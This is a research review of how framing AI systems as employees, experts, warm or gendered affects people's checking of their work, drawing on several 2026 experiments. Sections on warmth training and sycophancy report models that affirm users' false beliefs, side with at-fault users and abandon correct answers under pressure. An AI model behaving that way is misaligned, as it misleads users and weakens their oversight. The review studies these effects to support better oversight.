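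A direct test would give the same robot a masculine voice for some participants and a feminine one for others. Researchers could then record how soon people first object, how often they object and whether they stop. Some of the orders would also have to be mistaken, because renaming files is only tedious and a person who keeps doing it has not missed an error. For example, Marcus could tell participants to give a supplier 30 days' notice when the contract on the desk requires 90.

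## Do people check an AI's work differently when it is called an employee or an expert?

On average, calling an AI system an employee doesn't seem to change how well people check its work. In the one large experiment on this label, managers found about as many planted errors in a document whether they thought an "AI employee" had written it or they had used an "AI tool". Managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisational charts did worse with the AI employee, but that result is less certain than press reports suggest. Labels such as "expert" and "novice" affect how readily people accept advice, which is different from how many mistakes they catch.

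### The "AI employee" experiment

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Wiles works at Boston University, and the other researchers work at the BCG Henderson Institute, the consultancy BCG's research arm. Of the managers, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their firm lists AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart.

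About a week later, the researchers invited the same people to review five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget documents. Both groups had 20 minutes to review as many as possible, and could highlight, flag and comment on the text. Of the 857 who took part, 44 failed an attention check, which left 813 for the analysis.

Everyone in the same field saw the same drafts, but each group was told something different about who wrote them. One group (261 people) read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Another (274) read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, "your AI employee", who reported to them and appeared on the department's chart. A third (278) read much the same about Alex, a human employee. Alex can be a man's or a woman's name, so the experiment tests the role label, not gender.

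The introductions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. Those in the employee group read about a named AI, ALEX-3, that had been on the team for six months and had done the drafting. Changing only the word "tool" to "employee" might therefore produce a different result.

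### No difference on average

The table shows the results for all 813 managers. The figures for the two employee groups are the tool group's average plus the estimated effect of the label.

| All managers | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Planted errors found (recall) | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Flags that were correct (precision) | 71% | 68% | 70% |
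| Asked for extra review when it could cost them | 46% | 48% | 45% |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 59% | 58% | 56% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the AI employee's effect on F1 runs from a drop of about four points to a gain of about three on a 0-to-100 scale, so a large average effect is unlikely.

The label made people more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee, but no better or worse at finding the errors. About 58% of the tool group said they would be comfortable managing one, compared with 69% of the group that had just reviewed ALEX-3's drafts.

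Some managers may not have noticed the label. When the researchers asked who had drafted the documents, 24% of the tool group and 11% of the AI-employee group got it wrong. A label that everyone noticed might have had a larger effect. But managers missed about six in ten of the planted errors whoever they thought had written the drafts. This is a much bigger problem for oversight than any difference between the labels.

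### Managers whose firms list AI agents

Wiles and colleagues then looked separately at managers whose firms already list AI agents on a chart ("listing firms"). They reasoned that the label "AI employee" may be "cheap talk" in a firm that treats AI as software, but that managers will take it seriously where AI agents have an official place. The table gives the main estimates for these managers.

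| Managers in listing firms | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Recall | 37% | 30% |
| Precision | 70% | 62% |
| Asked for extra review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

There were no comparable changes among managers in other firms.

Recall and precision both fell when managers reviewed ALEX-3's drafts, which looks more like careless reading than greater trust. If managers had trusted ALEX-3 more, they should have raised fewer flags, and a larger share of those flags should have been correct. The evidence on precision is weaker, because the label's effect on it did not differ significantly between listing firms and other firms. Still, managers who reviewed ALEX-3's drafts were no more confident about signing them off. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of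 calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles describes their attitude as "it's already not my job" rather than a belief that the work was good.

The requests for extra review are harder to interpret. The researchers expected most managers to ask for another reviewer if nothing was at stake, so they offered the choice twice, first without a stake and then with one. In the first version, 97% of the tool group asked. In the second, managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had found fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had found more than half. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described the extra requests as "passing the buck" in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026).

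But the average manager found only 41% of the errors, so asking was often the right decision. In listing firms, the share of managers whose decision matched their actual performance rose from about half in the tool group to about two-thirds in the AI-employee group. Their decisions did not match their own view of their performance any better, so they may not have known that they were making the right decision.

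Extra reviews would roughly make up for the weaker checking if second reviewers were as good as the managers in the tool group, but this would take 22 more reviews per 100 managers. The share of errors eventually found is the manager's own recall, plus the share the manager missed × the chance of a second review × s, where s is the share of the remaining errors that the second reviewer finds. On the headline figures, this is 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.50 × s for the tool and 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.72 × s for the AI employee. The two are equal when s is about 0.37, which matches the tool group's recall. Second reviewers may do worse than this, since errors that one reader has missed are probably harder to spot than average. The experiment doesn't show how well they do, because the researchers did not observe the second review or the final quality, as Heil (2026) points out in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*,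 a blog post on a later version of the paper.

### Whose mistake is it?

Wiles and colleagues explain the difference in terms of responsibility. Managers who use a tool are signing off their own work, as they would with a spreadsheet, but when they receive a draft from an employee, they are supervising someone else's work and can more naturally blame the author for mistakes. Research on accountability suggests that people check more carefully when they expect to have to justify a decision themselves.

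Wiles told HCAMag that someone who started calling their spreadsheet "Steve" might eventually believe that Steve had made the mistake. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, reports that a manager told the researchers about something similar at one firm, where people ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake when something goes wrong.

Some of the responsibility can move to a human employee such as Alex, because the firm can retrain them, give them a poor review or eventually dismiss them. None of this would matter to ALEX-3. Wiles and colleagues call the result an "accountability wedge", a gap between whom people blame and who can be held responsible.

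The experiment included a human employee, Alex, to test whether managers miss more errors whenever a subordinate does the drafting, which would make the finding about delegation in general. According to the researchers' estimates for listing firms, managers did not miss more errors in Alex's drafts. Compared with the tool group, they scored about five points higher on F1, asked for extra review 14 points less often and took six points more responsibility. The researchers conclude that managers treat an AI employee neither as a tool nor as a person.

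Another possible reason for the difference is that the introduction called Alex, but not ALEX-3, "a recent hire", which could have prompted managers to look harder.

The experiment also can't show that blaming the AI made managers careless. The researchers asked about responsibility after the review, so managers might have blamed the AI because they knew they had skimmed the documents.

### How secure is the result for listing firms?

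If 23% of each group worked in listing firms, there were only about 60 such managers in the tool group, 63 in the AI-employee group and 64 in the human-employee group. The published effects on F1 imply the same share. The average effect (−0.004) must be a weighted average of the effects in other firms (+0.015) and in listing firms (−0.069), which gives listing firms a weight of 0.019 ÷ 0.084, or 23%. Only 713 of the 813 managers have an F1 score, so the comparison of error detection in listing firms includes only about 55 people per group.

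The statistical model also makes the effects look larger than a direct comparison would. Managers in listing firms may differ from other managers in ways unrelated to the label, and the model has to account for those differences to isolate the label's effect. Wiles and colleagues estimated the differences from the tool and human-employee groups combined to gain precision. This works only if managers in listing firms differ from other managers in the same way in both groups.

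The gap between listing firms and other firms in how much responsibility was assigned to the AI system clearly differed between the tool and human-employee groups. In the tool group, the AI system's share was 19% in listing firms and 12% in other firms, a gap of seven points. In the human-employee group, it was zero in both because no AI was involved. Combining the groups gives a gap of about three points, and much of the rest of the seven-point gap is included in the model's estimate of the AI-employee label's effect.

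It is possible to work back roughly from the published coefficients to a direct comparison between the AI-employee and tool groups in listing firms.

| Effect of "AI employee" in listing firms | Headline estimate | Rough direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| F1 (points out of 100) | −7 | −5 |
| Requests for extra review (percentage points) | +22 | +19 |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | −9 | −5 |
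| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | +8 | +5 |

With about 55 people per group, the F1 gap would have a standard error of about four points, so a five-point fall could easily be due to chance. The fall in managers' own responsibility would be no larger than its standard error. Only the rise in requests for extra review would be about twice its standard error. The best-supported finding is therefore that these managers asked for more extra review, and the evidence that they caught fewer errors is weaker.

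The same method makes the human-employee group look better, because the model compares its results with a baseline that includes the AI-employee group's poor scores. In a direct comparison with the tool group, the human-employee group's advantage on F1 would be only two or three points. HCAMag's report that only the human employee's work got careful scrutiny is therefore poorly supported. The draft's second analysis uses the human employee as the reference group, but it adds no independent support because it is the same model rearranged, with key coefficients identical to three decimal places.

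The figures in the draft show 90% intervals, which are about a sixth narrower than the usual 95% intervals. In the model's estimates, the difference between listing firms and other firms is significant at the 5% level for F1 and at the 1% level for requests for review, but only at the 10% level for either measure of responsibility.

It matters, too, whether the researchers planned to split the managers in this way. The experiment's public registration, Bedard and colleagues' *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), lists the three groups and the outcomes but does not mention organisational charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. Heil writes that the split was not the main one the researchers had registered. When researchers can divide a sample in several ways, at least one division may show an effect by luck. (The registration also dates the experiment to January 2026, so the draft's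 "January 2025" is probably a slip.)

Firms were not randomly assigned to list AI agents. Managers in listing firms were more likely to work for companies with over 10,000 employees (31% versus 17%) and to be below director level (43% versus 30%). They were also more likely to say they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% versus 59%), yet they found fewer errors even in the tool group. Wiles and colleagues found that daily AI use, working in the technology industry and firm size did not produce the same pattern, but they report no such check for seniority. Even if the pattern is real, it shows how managers in listing firms respond to an introductory paragraph, not that adding an AI agent to a chart makes anyone check less.

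A repeat of the study would need about 270 managers from listing firms in each group, roughly five times as many as the original had, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall in F1.

### What happened to the result in later versions

Wiles and colleagues marked the March 2026 draft as preliminary. The abstract for an April talk, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), gives the same 16% fall in error catching, as does HCAMag's account of a July version. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises the researchers' article in Harvard Business Review, gives 18%. Heil, describing the version available in November, gives 17%.

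These differences between versions are trivial. Switching measures changes the result about as much. In the March draft, the 16% is the fall in F1 (0.069 ÷ 0.44), while recall, the share of errors caught, fell by 19% (0.071 ÷ 0.37).

A more serious problem is that some accounts leave out the finding that there was no significant effect overall. BCG says in its summary that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was "framed as an employee", but doesn't mention that this applies to fewer than a quarter of them. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues omit the same information in the opening of their Harvard Business Review article, as does Rogelberg in his Fortune report. Krass and Heil both include the overall finding.

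Rogelberg also reports that people in the AI-employee group worried more about their jobs and had less trust in how their company would use AI. In the March draft, both findings come from the survey, in which managers whose leaders call AI a teammate reported more worry and less trust. The experiment found no effect on job worries.

### Experts, novices and toddlers

"Employee" says little about how good a system is. Earlier researchers tested labels that do.

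Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann published two studies in 2007 on the subject of Madhavan's doctoral thesis, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability* (Madhavan, 2005). "Pedigree" means whether people are told that an adviser is a novice or an expert. In the first study, people only read descriptions of the advisers. They trusted an automated novice more than a human novice, but trusted a human expert more than an automated expert.

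In the second study, people screened luggage images with help from one of these advisers, which was right either 90% or 70% of the time. They accepted more advice from the automated novice than from the human novice. But when the adviser was right only 70% of the time, its mistakes made people rely less on the automated expert than on the human expert. An expert label raises expectations, and people seem to rely less on a machine that fails to meet them.

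That protects users only if they notice the mistakes. In luggage screening, people could learn from experience how reliable the adviser was. An office manager who never opens the supplier's contract won't discover that Marcus got the notice period wrong, so Marcus's reputation as a senior adviser won't suffer.

*Who's the real expert here?* used similar descriptions in a military task, where people chose a convoy's route through an area with roadside bombs and insurgents. They trusted the human adviser more than the automated one, unless the automated one was described as far more expert. Trust strongly predicted whose advice they relied on.

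Researchers had long disagreed about whether people prefer advice from algorithms or from humans. In *Who is the Expert?* (2021), Yoyo Hou and Malte Jung produced both preferences by changing only how they described the human and the algorithm. According to *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), the descriptions changed how competent each adviser seemed, which in turn changed what people did. A comparison between "an AI" and "a person" therefore depends heavily on which AI and which person people have in mind. The same caution applies to comparing ALEX-3 with a recent hire.

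The user's own expertise also matters. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in the relevant field. An expert label may therefore sway experienced finance managers less than the members of the public who take part in many experiments.

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe and colleagues (2020) varied the competence and warmth implied by a chatbot's description. They described it to different people as a "trained professional travel assistant" (competent and warm), a "shrewd travel executive" (competent and cold), a "toddler" (incompetent and warm) or an "inexperienced teenager" (incompetent and cold). A person actually typed the chatbot's replies, without knowing which description the user had seen.

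People who had read one of the less competent descriptions expected little and were pleasantly surprised. They rated the chatbot better afterwards and were more willing to use it and cooperate with it. In another of the studies, however, people were more eager to try a chatbot that sounded competent. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to advertise a chatbot as an expert, even if users would end up happier with one described as a toddler. These results cover only liking and willingness to use, so they don't show whether people would check travel bookings more closely if the chatbot making them were described as a toddler.

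### Does low status invite checking?

Most people would expect to read a trainee's draft more closely than a senior partner's. Research on novice and expert labels gives this some support, since people expect less of a novice. But someone who accepts less of a novice's advice may be rejecting more correct and incorrect advice alike, without checking it more closely.

In the AI-employee experiment, managers on average found no more of ALEX-3's errors than the tool's, even though ALEX-3 reported to them. This gives no support to the idea that people check a subordinate more closely than a tool. However, Wiles and colleagues did not describe ALEX-3 as junior or unskilled, and they did not test an AI that ranked above the manager, so their results can't show whether people check a low-ranking AI more than a high-ranking one.

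A role label can indicate both how good the work is likely to be and whose work it is. "Novice" implies that mistakes are likely, while "employee" suggests that the work belongs to somebody else, who should already have taken care over it. Expecting mistakes should encourage checking and seeing the work as somebody else's should discourage it, so "junior AI employee" might have no overall effect even if managers respond to both parts of the label. Status characteristics theory is about expected ability, so it applies mainly to how good the work is likely to be. The stereotype content model predicts neglect, which could look much like treating the work as somebody else's. Managers might be pleasant to ALEX-3 but not read its drafts properly.

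An experiment could test whether expected quality or ownership matters more by giving managers the same contract summary, with its 30-day error, and the contract itself. Each manager would read either that they had written the summary with a basic or expert tool, or that a junior or senior AI employee had written it. If expected quality matters most, managers should open the contract more often for the basic tool and the junior employee. If ownership matters most, they should open it more often for either tool than for either employee.

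## Does a warm manner make people less likely to catch an AI's mistakes?

A warm manner may make people somewhat more willing to accept an AI's wrong answers, but only one of four experiments suggests this, and its result is uncertain. There is better evidence that training a model to sound warm makes it less accurate, which leaves users with more mistakes to catch.

Warmth could therefore lead to more uncaught errors in two ways. Users might check a warm AI's answers less, or agree with them more readily, even when the answers are the same. A warm model might also make more mistakes or tell users what they want to hear. In the contract example, Emma's friendly voice might discourage the office manager from opening the contract, or the training that made Emma friendly might have produced the wrong notice period. Researchers isolate the effect on users by keeping the AI's answers the same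 and varying only its manner, and they isolate the effect on the model by counting its errors without involving users.

### A friendly chatbot that is wrong half the time

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, with a chatbot's answer beside each one. For each participant, the chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. The researchers chose questions that chatbots tend to get wrong, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants. Participants could question the chatbot further or look anywhere online, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

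Some participants used a neutral chatbot and others used a warm one. The warm answers were the neutral ones rewritten, so the facts were the same. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", included emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78.

The table shows the effect of the warm manner as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

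| Outcome | Odds ratio, warm against neutral | p |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.05 | 0.030 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was right | 1.93 | 0.057 |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.347 |
| Answering correctly, all questions | 1.20 | 0.225 |
| Visiting any website other than an AI tool | 0.55 | 0.502 |

An odds ratio of 2.05 means that someone who would accept half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of the warm chatbot's. The 95% interval is wide, from 52% to 80%.

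In Yazan and colleagues' study, warmth probably made participants readier to agree with whatever the chatbot told them. The paper concludes that warmth increases agreement specifically when the chatbot is wrong, but the effects on right and wrong answers are almost the same size, even though their p-values fall on either side of 0.05. In signal detection terms, participants' criterion for objecting probably rose while their sensitivity stayed the same. That would also explain why overall accuracy hardly changed, since the chatbot was right half the time and agreeing more often helped on some questions and hurt on others.

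Participants' accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong fell by less than their agreement with it rose. Each question had four options, so some people who accepted the warm chatbot's wrong answer would probably have picked a different wrong answer otherwise.

Participants showed no sign of checking the warm chatbot less, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. Checking seemed to be mostly habit. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, and those who trusted chatbots in general visited these sites less. Checking also did not guarantee that people caught the error. Visits to ordinary websites did not predict accuracy, but people who tended to consult other AI tools scored higher.

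Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them counted this warmth against the chatbot. One complained that it was "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". The researchers infer that warmth influences people without their noticing, especially when sources conflict. That is possible, but participants would also rarely mention warmth if it had little effect on them.

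The main result is fragile for two other reasons. The researchers had predicted that warmth would increase agreement with the chatbot's answers in general, but this effect was not significant (p = 0.077). One of the "wrong" answers is also debatable. The question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009 (France) as correct and 2000 (Estonia) as wrong, but they acknowledge that 2000 is correct under a slightly different reading.

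### Experiments in which warmth did not sway people

Two earlier findings by the same researchers suggested that a warm assistant might be more persuasive, but their next experiment found nearly the opposite. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the UK read about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

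The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but its manner was either neutral or warm, which meant praising participants' questions and using a few emojis. It also either explained its points in general terms or personalised them with comparisons from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

The neutral assistant without personalisation was the most persuasive. Adding warmth alone made people's confidence in the experts fall about 7 points less (β = −0.150, p = 0.031). When the assistant also personalised its explanations, warmth made confidence fall about 4 points more, according to the model's coefficients. Averaged over both kinds of explanation, warmth reduced persuasion by only 1.5 points, so the safest reading is that it did not make the assistant more persuasive.

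Warmth had no detectable effect on the decision (p = 0.607). With each version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. This is a lot of deference to an AI over experts, but the people who changed their minds had not necessarily made a mistake, because Yazan and colleagues designed the scenario so that neither side was correct.

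A warm voice had no more effect than warm wording. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people, most under 35, diagnosed eight patients from short symptom descriptions. Participants chose one of three diagnoses, heard an AI's recommendation and chose again. The AI confirmed their first choice for half of the patients and contradicted it for the other half. Each participant heard four recommendations in an expressive, humanlike voice with breaths and hesitations, and four in a flat synthetic voice.

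Participants rated the humanlike voice as warmer, more pleasant and more trustworthy, but not more competent. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed, and the voice made no significant difference. The statistical model's coefficients imply that participants changed their diagnosis after a contradiction about 45% of the time with the humanlike voice and 42% with the machine-like one. With only 162 contradictions per voice, the study could have missed a true gap of ten percentage points. The humanlike voice also sounded more clearly female, so the experiment varied a gender cue along with warmth and found no clear effect of the two combined.

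Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effect of an AI's tone separately from whether it agreed with the user. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a personal dispute, such as a conflict with relatives. They read an AI's verdict that they were in the right or in the wrong, written either in a neutral, machine-like style or in the tone of a close friend. The verdict strongly affected how right people felt and how willing they were to apologise, but the tone had no significant effect on either.

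*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), a study of a related question, also suggests that what an AI says influences people more than how it says it. In the study, 240 people with experience of the stock market ranked three drug companies as investments, discussed them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and then ranked them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it did not. When it matched its style to the participant's personality, 53% changed their ranking, compared with 41% when it did not, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Matching style also did not bring people's rankings closer to the AI's. People swayed by the tailored arguments did not rate the AI as more likeable or trustworthy, so ratings alone would not have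 shown its influence.

### Why the results differ

| Task | People | Was there a right answer? | Effect of a warmer manner on people's judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual quiz | 199 | Yes | More agreement with wrong answers |
| Flood budget | 407 | No | No detectable change in decisions |
| Diagnosis from symptoms | 81 | Not scored | No detectable change in decisions |
| Personal disputes | 804 | Only an online community's verdict | No detectable change in how right people felt |

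How the researchers created warmth can't explain the difference between the quiz and the flood budget, since the same team used much the same mix of praise and emojis in both. The assistant's role is a more likely explanation. The quiz chatbot was answering a question, whereas the flood assistant was arguing against experts, and people may be suspicious of praise from someone who is trying to persuade them. Yazan and colleagues suggest this too, and add that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent in a serious discussion about public money, but they tested neither explanation.

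The researchers also suggest that warmth matters mainly when people are uncertain, as they were in the quiz when sources disagreed. This is less convincing, because participants knew nothing about the invented flood barrier and should have been at least as uncertain about it. The researchers reply that a wrong decision about an imaginary city had no personal consequences, but the quiz had little at stake either, since a wrong answer cost participants only about ten pence.

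The difference could be chance. The warmth effects in the quiz and the flood experiment both have p-values of about 0.03, and both studies tested warmth against several outcomes. The flood experiment was large enough to reliably detect only effects of 0.20 or more, and the effect it found was 0.15. When small studies find significant effects, those effects are often larger than the true ones.

These experiments suggest that a warm manner has little or no effect on how often people follow an AI. But only the quiz measured agreement with answers known to be wrong, so it is the most relevant to oversight. We would learn more from a larger repeat of the quiz, with questions whose answers are harder to dispute, than from another study of persuasion.

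### How training for warmth changes the model

In all four experiments, the researchers controlled what the AI told people. A company that makes an assistant friendlier may also unintentionally change the content of its answers.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, created warm versions of five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbot's replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained each model further on the rewritten replies, then compared the warm version with the original on questions with checkable answers.

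| Type of question | Extra errors by the warm versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical reasoning | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.2 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |
| Any, when the user also expressed sadness | 11.9 |
| Any, when the user also stated a false belief | 11.0 |
| Any, when the user did so and expressed an emotion | 12.1 |

These increases are substantial, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The study's summary gives a larger range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions, because the average increase was below 10 points for each of the four types of question.

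According to *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's web page about the study, most models will explain that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response" to having one.

Users' sadness widened the gap between the warm and original versions the most. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness did not change it significantly. When users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, the gap narrowed to 5.2 points. One plausible explanation is that the models learned to soften the truth when they learned a human style, as people often do to comfort someone or avoid a quarrel.

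Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm versions refused harmful requests at rates similar to the originals. They also did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so the training had not damaged their general abilities. Their answers were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The best evidence that warmth itself was responsible comes from two models that the researchers trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Those models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better.

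Companies can also make an assistant warm through written instructions, without further training. When the researchers tried this with two models, errors increased less consistently and usually by a smaller amount. They still rose by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in the other when the user stated a false belief.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) later published the study in *Nature*, changing "makes them less reliable" in the title to the more careful "can reduce accuracy". The University of Oxford's headline, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), goes further than the evidence. The study compared versions of the same models, most of them released in 2024, and did not compare friendly commercial chatbots with unfriendly ones. The researchers also trained only for warmth, and it is unclear how many of the extra errors would remain if a company trained for accuracy as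 well.

A warmer assistant could leave more errors in users' work even if warmth affects only the model, and if it also makes users accept more wrong answers, the two effects multiply. Suppose a neutral assistant gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong and users accept half of those, so 10 errors get through. The average effect of warmth training would raise the number of wrong answers to about 27. About 14 errors would then get through if users still accepted half, and about 18 if they accepted two-thirds, as the quiz result implies. These figures combine different tasks and models, so they only illustrate the mechanism.

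### What happens when the AI agrees with the user

The warm models' tendency to accept false beliefs matters for oversight because disagreement prompts people to think again. In the diagnosis experiment, participants took an average of 6.0 seconds to make their final choice after the AI contradicted them and 2.7 seconds after it agreed. When it agreed, their confidence rose by about one point on a seven-point scale, and they changed their diagnosis in 4 of 324 cases. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues warn that an AI that confirms a mistaken self-diagnosis could entrench it. Similarly, if the office manager tells Emma that the notice period is 30 days and Emma agrees, the manager is less likely to look it up.

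Cheng and colleagues studied this kind of agreement in disputes between people. They first tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a response that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The table shows how much the supportive AI changed people's views compared with the critical one, on seven-point scales.

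| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, manner varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, source varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Half of the participants apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person after a supportive response, compared with three-quarters after a critical one. Yet participants rated the supportive AI's answers as better and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They also trusted its ability and integrity 6% to 9% more.

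In the second experiment, people who thought a flattering response came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought it came from a person, but it influenced both groups just as much. Similarly, liking a warm voice did not make people follow its advice.

These experiments have no neutral comparison, which makes the size of the effect hard to interpret. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the critical AI in the live chat was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore come from harsh criticism lowering people's confidence rather than flattery raising it. Nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, so feeling more in the right was not always a mistake. The imagined disputes are better evidence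 of distorted judgement, because the community had found the person at fault in those cases.

### Accuracy and approval

If people dislike being contradicted, a company that relies on user ratings may end up with a less accurate assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one model, GPT-5.4-mini, without persona instructions and with instructions for three different personas. The "objective" persona was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. The other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic.

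| Persona | Correct on ordinary knowledge questions | Correct after repeated pressure from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The columns come from different sets of questions, so figures can be compared only within a column. The personas showed about the same level of knowledge, but differed greatly in whether they stuck to a correct answer when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong one. A test that doesn't include such challenges would miss this weakness.

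In the first of two studies with real users, 200 people each talked with one of the four versions about policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. They rated the objective persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the objective persona than with any other version, and trusted it less than the default version, which had no special instructions (3.73 against 4.26). The default version already agreed with users a great deal, and making it more sycophantic did not raise its ratings.

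People changed their opinions in roughly 37% of discussions, whichever version they used. But their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary version. The overall test for this outcome narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.056). If the effect is real, it could help oversight, because people who are less sure have a reason to check.

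In the second study, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them with feedback from the AI. They lengthened their drafts by about 15 words with the objective persona and 7 with the mildly sycophantic one. The final emails were about equally good with every version of the AI, so the franker feedback led people to write more but didn't measurably improve the result. But the emails were short and simple, which left little room for one kind of feedback to do better than another.

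Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they didn't vary tone and agreement separately. Users may have disliked the objective persona for disagreeing with them or for its cold tone. Users also never saw how the personas performed under pressure, so the ratings don't show that people would knowingly choose a less accurate assistant. Testing a persona that disagreed just as often but in a warm tone would help settle the question. The dispute experiment offers a hint, because agreeing with people raised their trust in the AI's integrity less when its tone was already warm, though that result was only just significant.

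### Sycophancy and gender together

In an undergraduate thesis, *Designed to Please*, Feuer (2026) tested whether sycophancy has a different effect when a voice assistant sounds like a woman. The 202 participants planned a trip with an assistant that sounded male or female and was either high or low in sycophancy. Feuer shares UNESCO's concern about what people learn about women from agreeable female voices.

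Sycophancy made no significant difference to any outcome, including trust and how far participants endorsed gender stereotypes. The voice's gender did not affect endorsement of stereotypes either. Participants rated the male-coded assistant as warmer than the female-coded one, although people usually expect women to be warmer. Both men and women had more emotional trust in an assistant of their own gender.

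That last result seems to conflict with the higher trust that Cheng and colleagues found in their live chat, but the thesis was too small to settle this. Sycophancy in the live chat raised trust in the AI's ability by about 0.3 standard deviations, judging by the published interval. A study with 202 people, like the thesis, would detect an effect that size only about 58% of the time. An assistant also has less to flatter when helping plan a trip, as in the thesis, than when discussing a quarrel in which the user may be at fault, as in the live chat.

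Feuer cautions that one short conversation is unlikely to change anyone's stereotypes, so the result is weak evidence about years of daily use. The finding that the male-coded assistant seemed warmer comes from a single student project with one task, and could be due to the particular voices used. The finding is a reason to measure how warm a voice seems before attributing an effect to its gender.

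## How reliable is this evidence, and does it apply to text-based assistants and agents?

The evidence is fairly good on how gender cues change people's impressions of a machine, but poor on whether those cues change how well people check its work. Many researchers never confirmed that participants perceived the intended gender, and most measured opinions instead of behaviour. People do assign a gender to text-only assistants, at least when asked to, but the impression is usually faint, and the studies of it did not test whether it affects how well people detect errors.

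### Did users perceive the intended gender?

*Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender* (Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research from 2014 to 2024 on robots, voice assistants and similar systems. It assessed 191 papers in full and excluded 54 (28%) because the researchers had varied an agent's gender without measuring whether anyone perceived it. The review's summary rounds this share up to a third.

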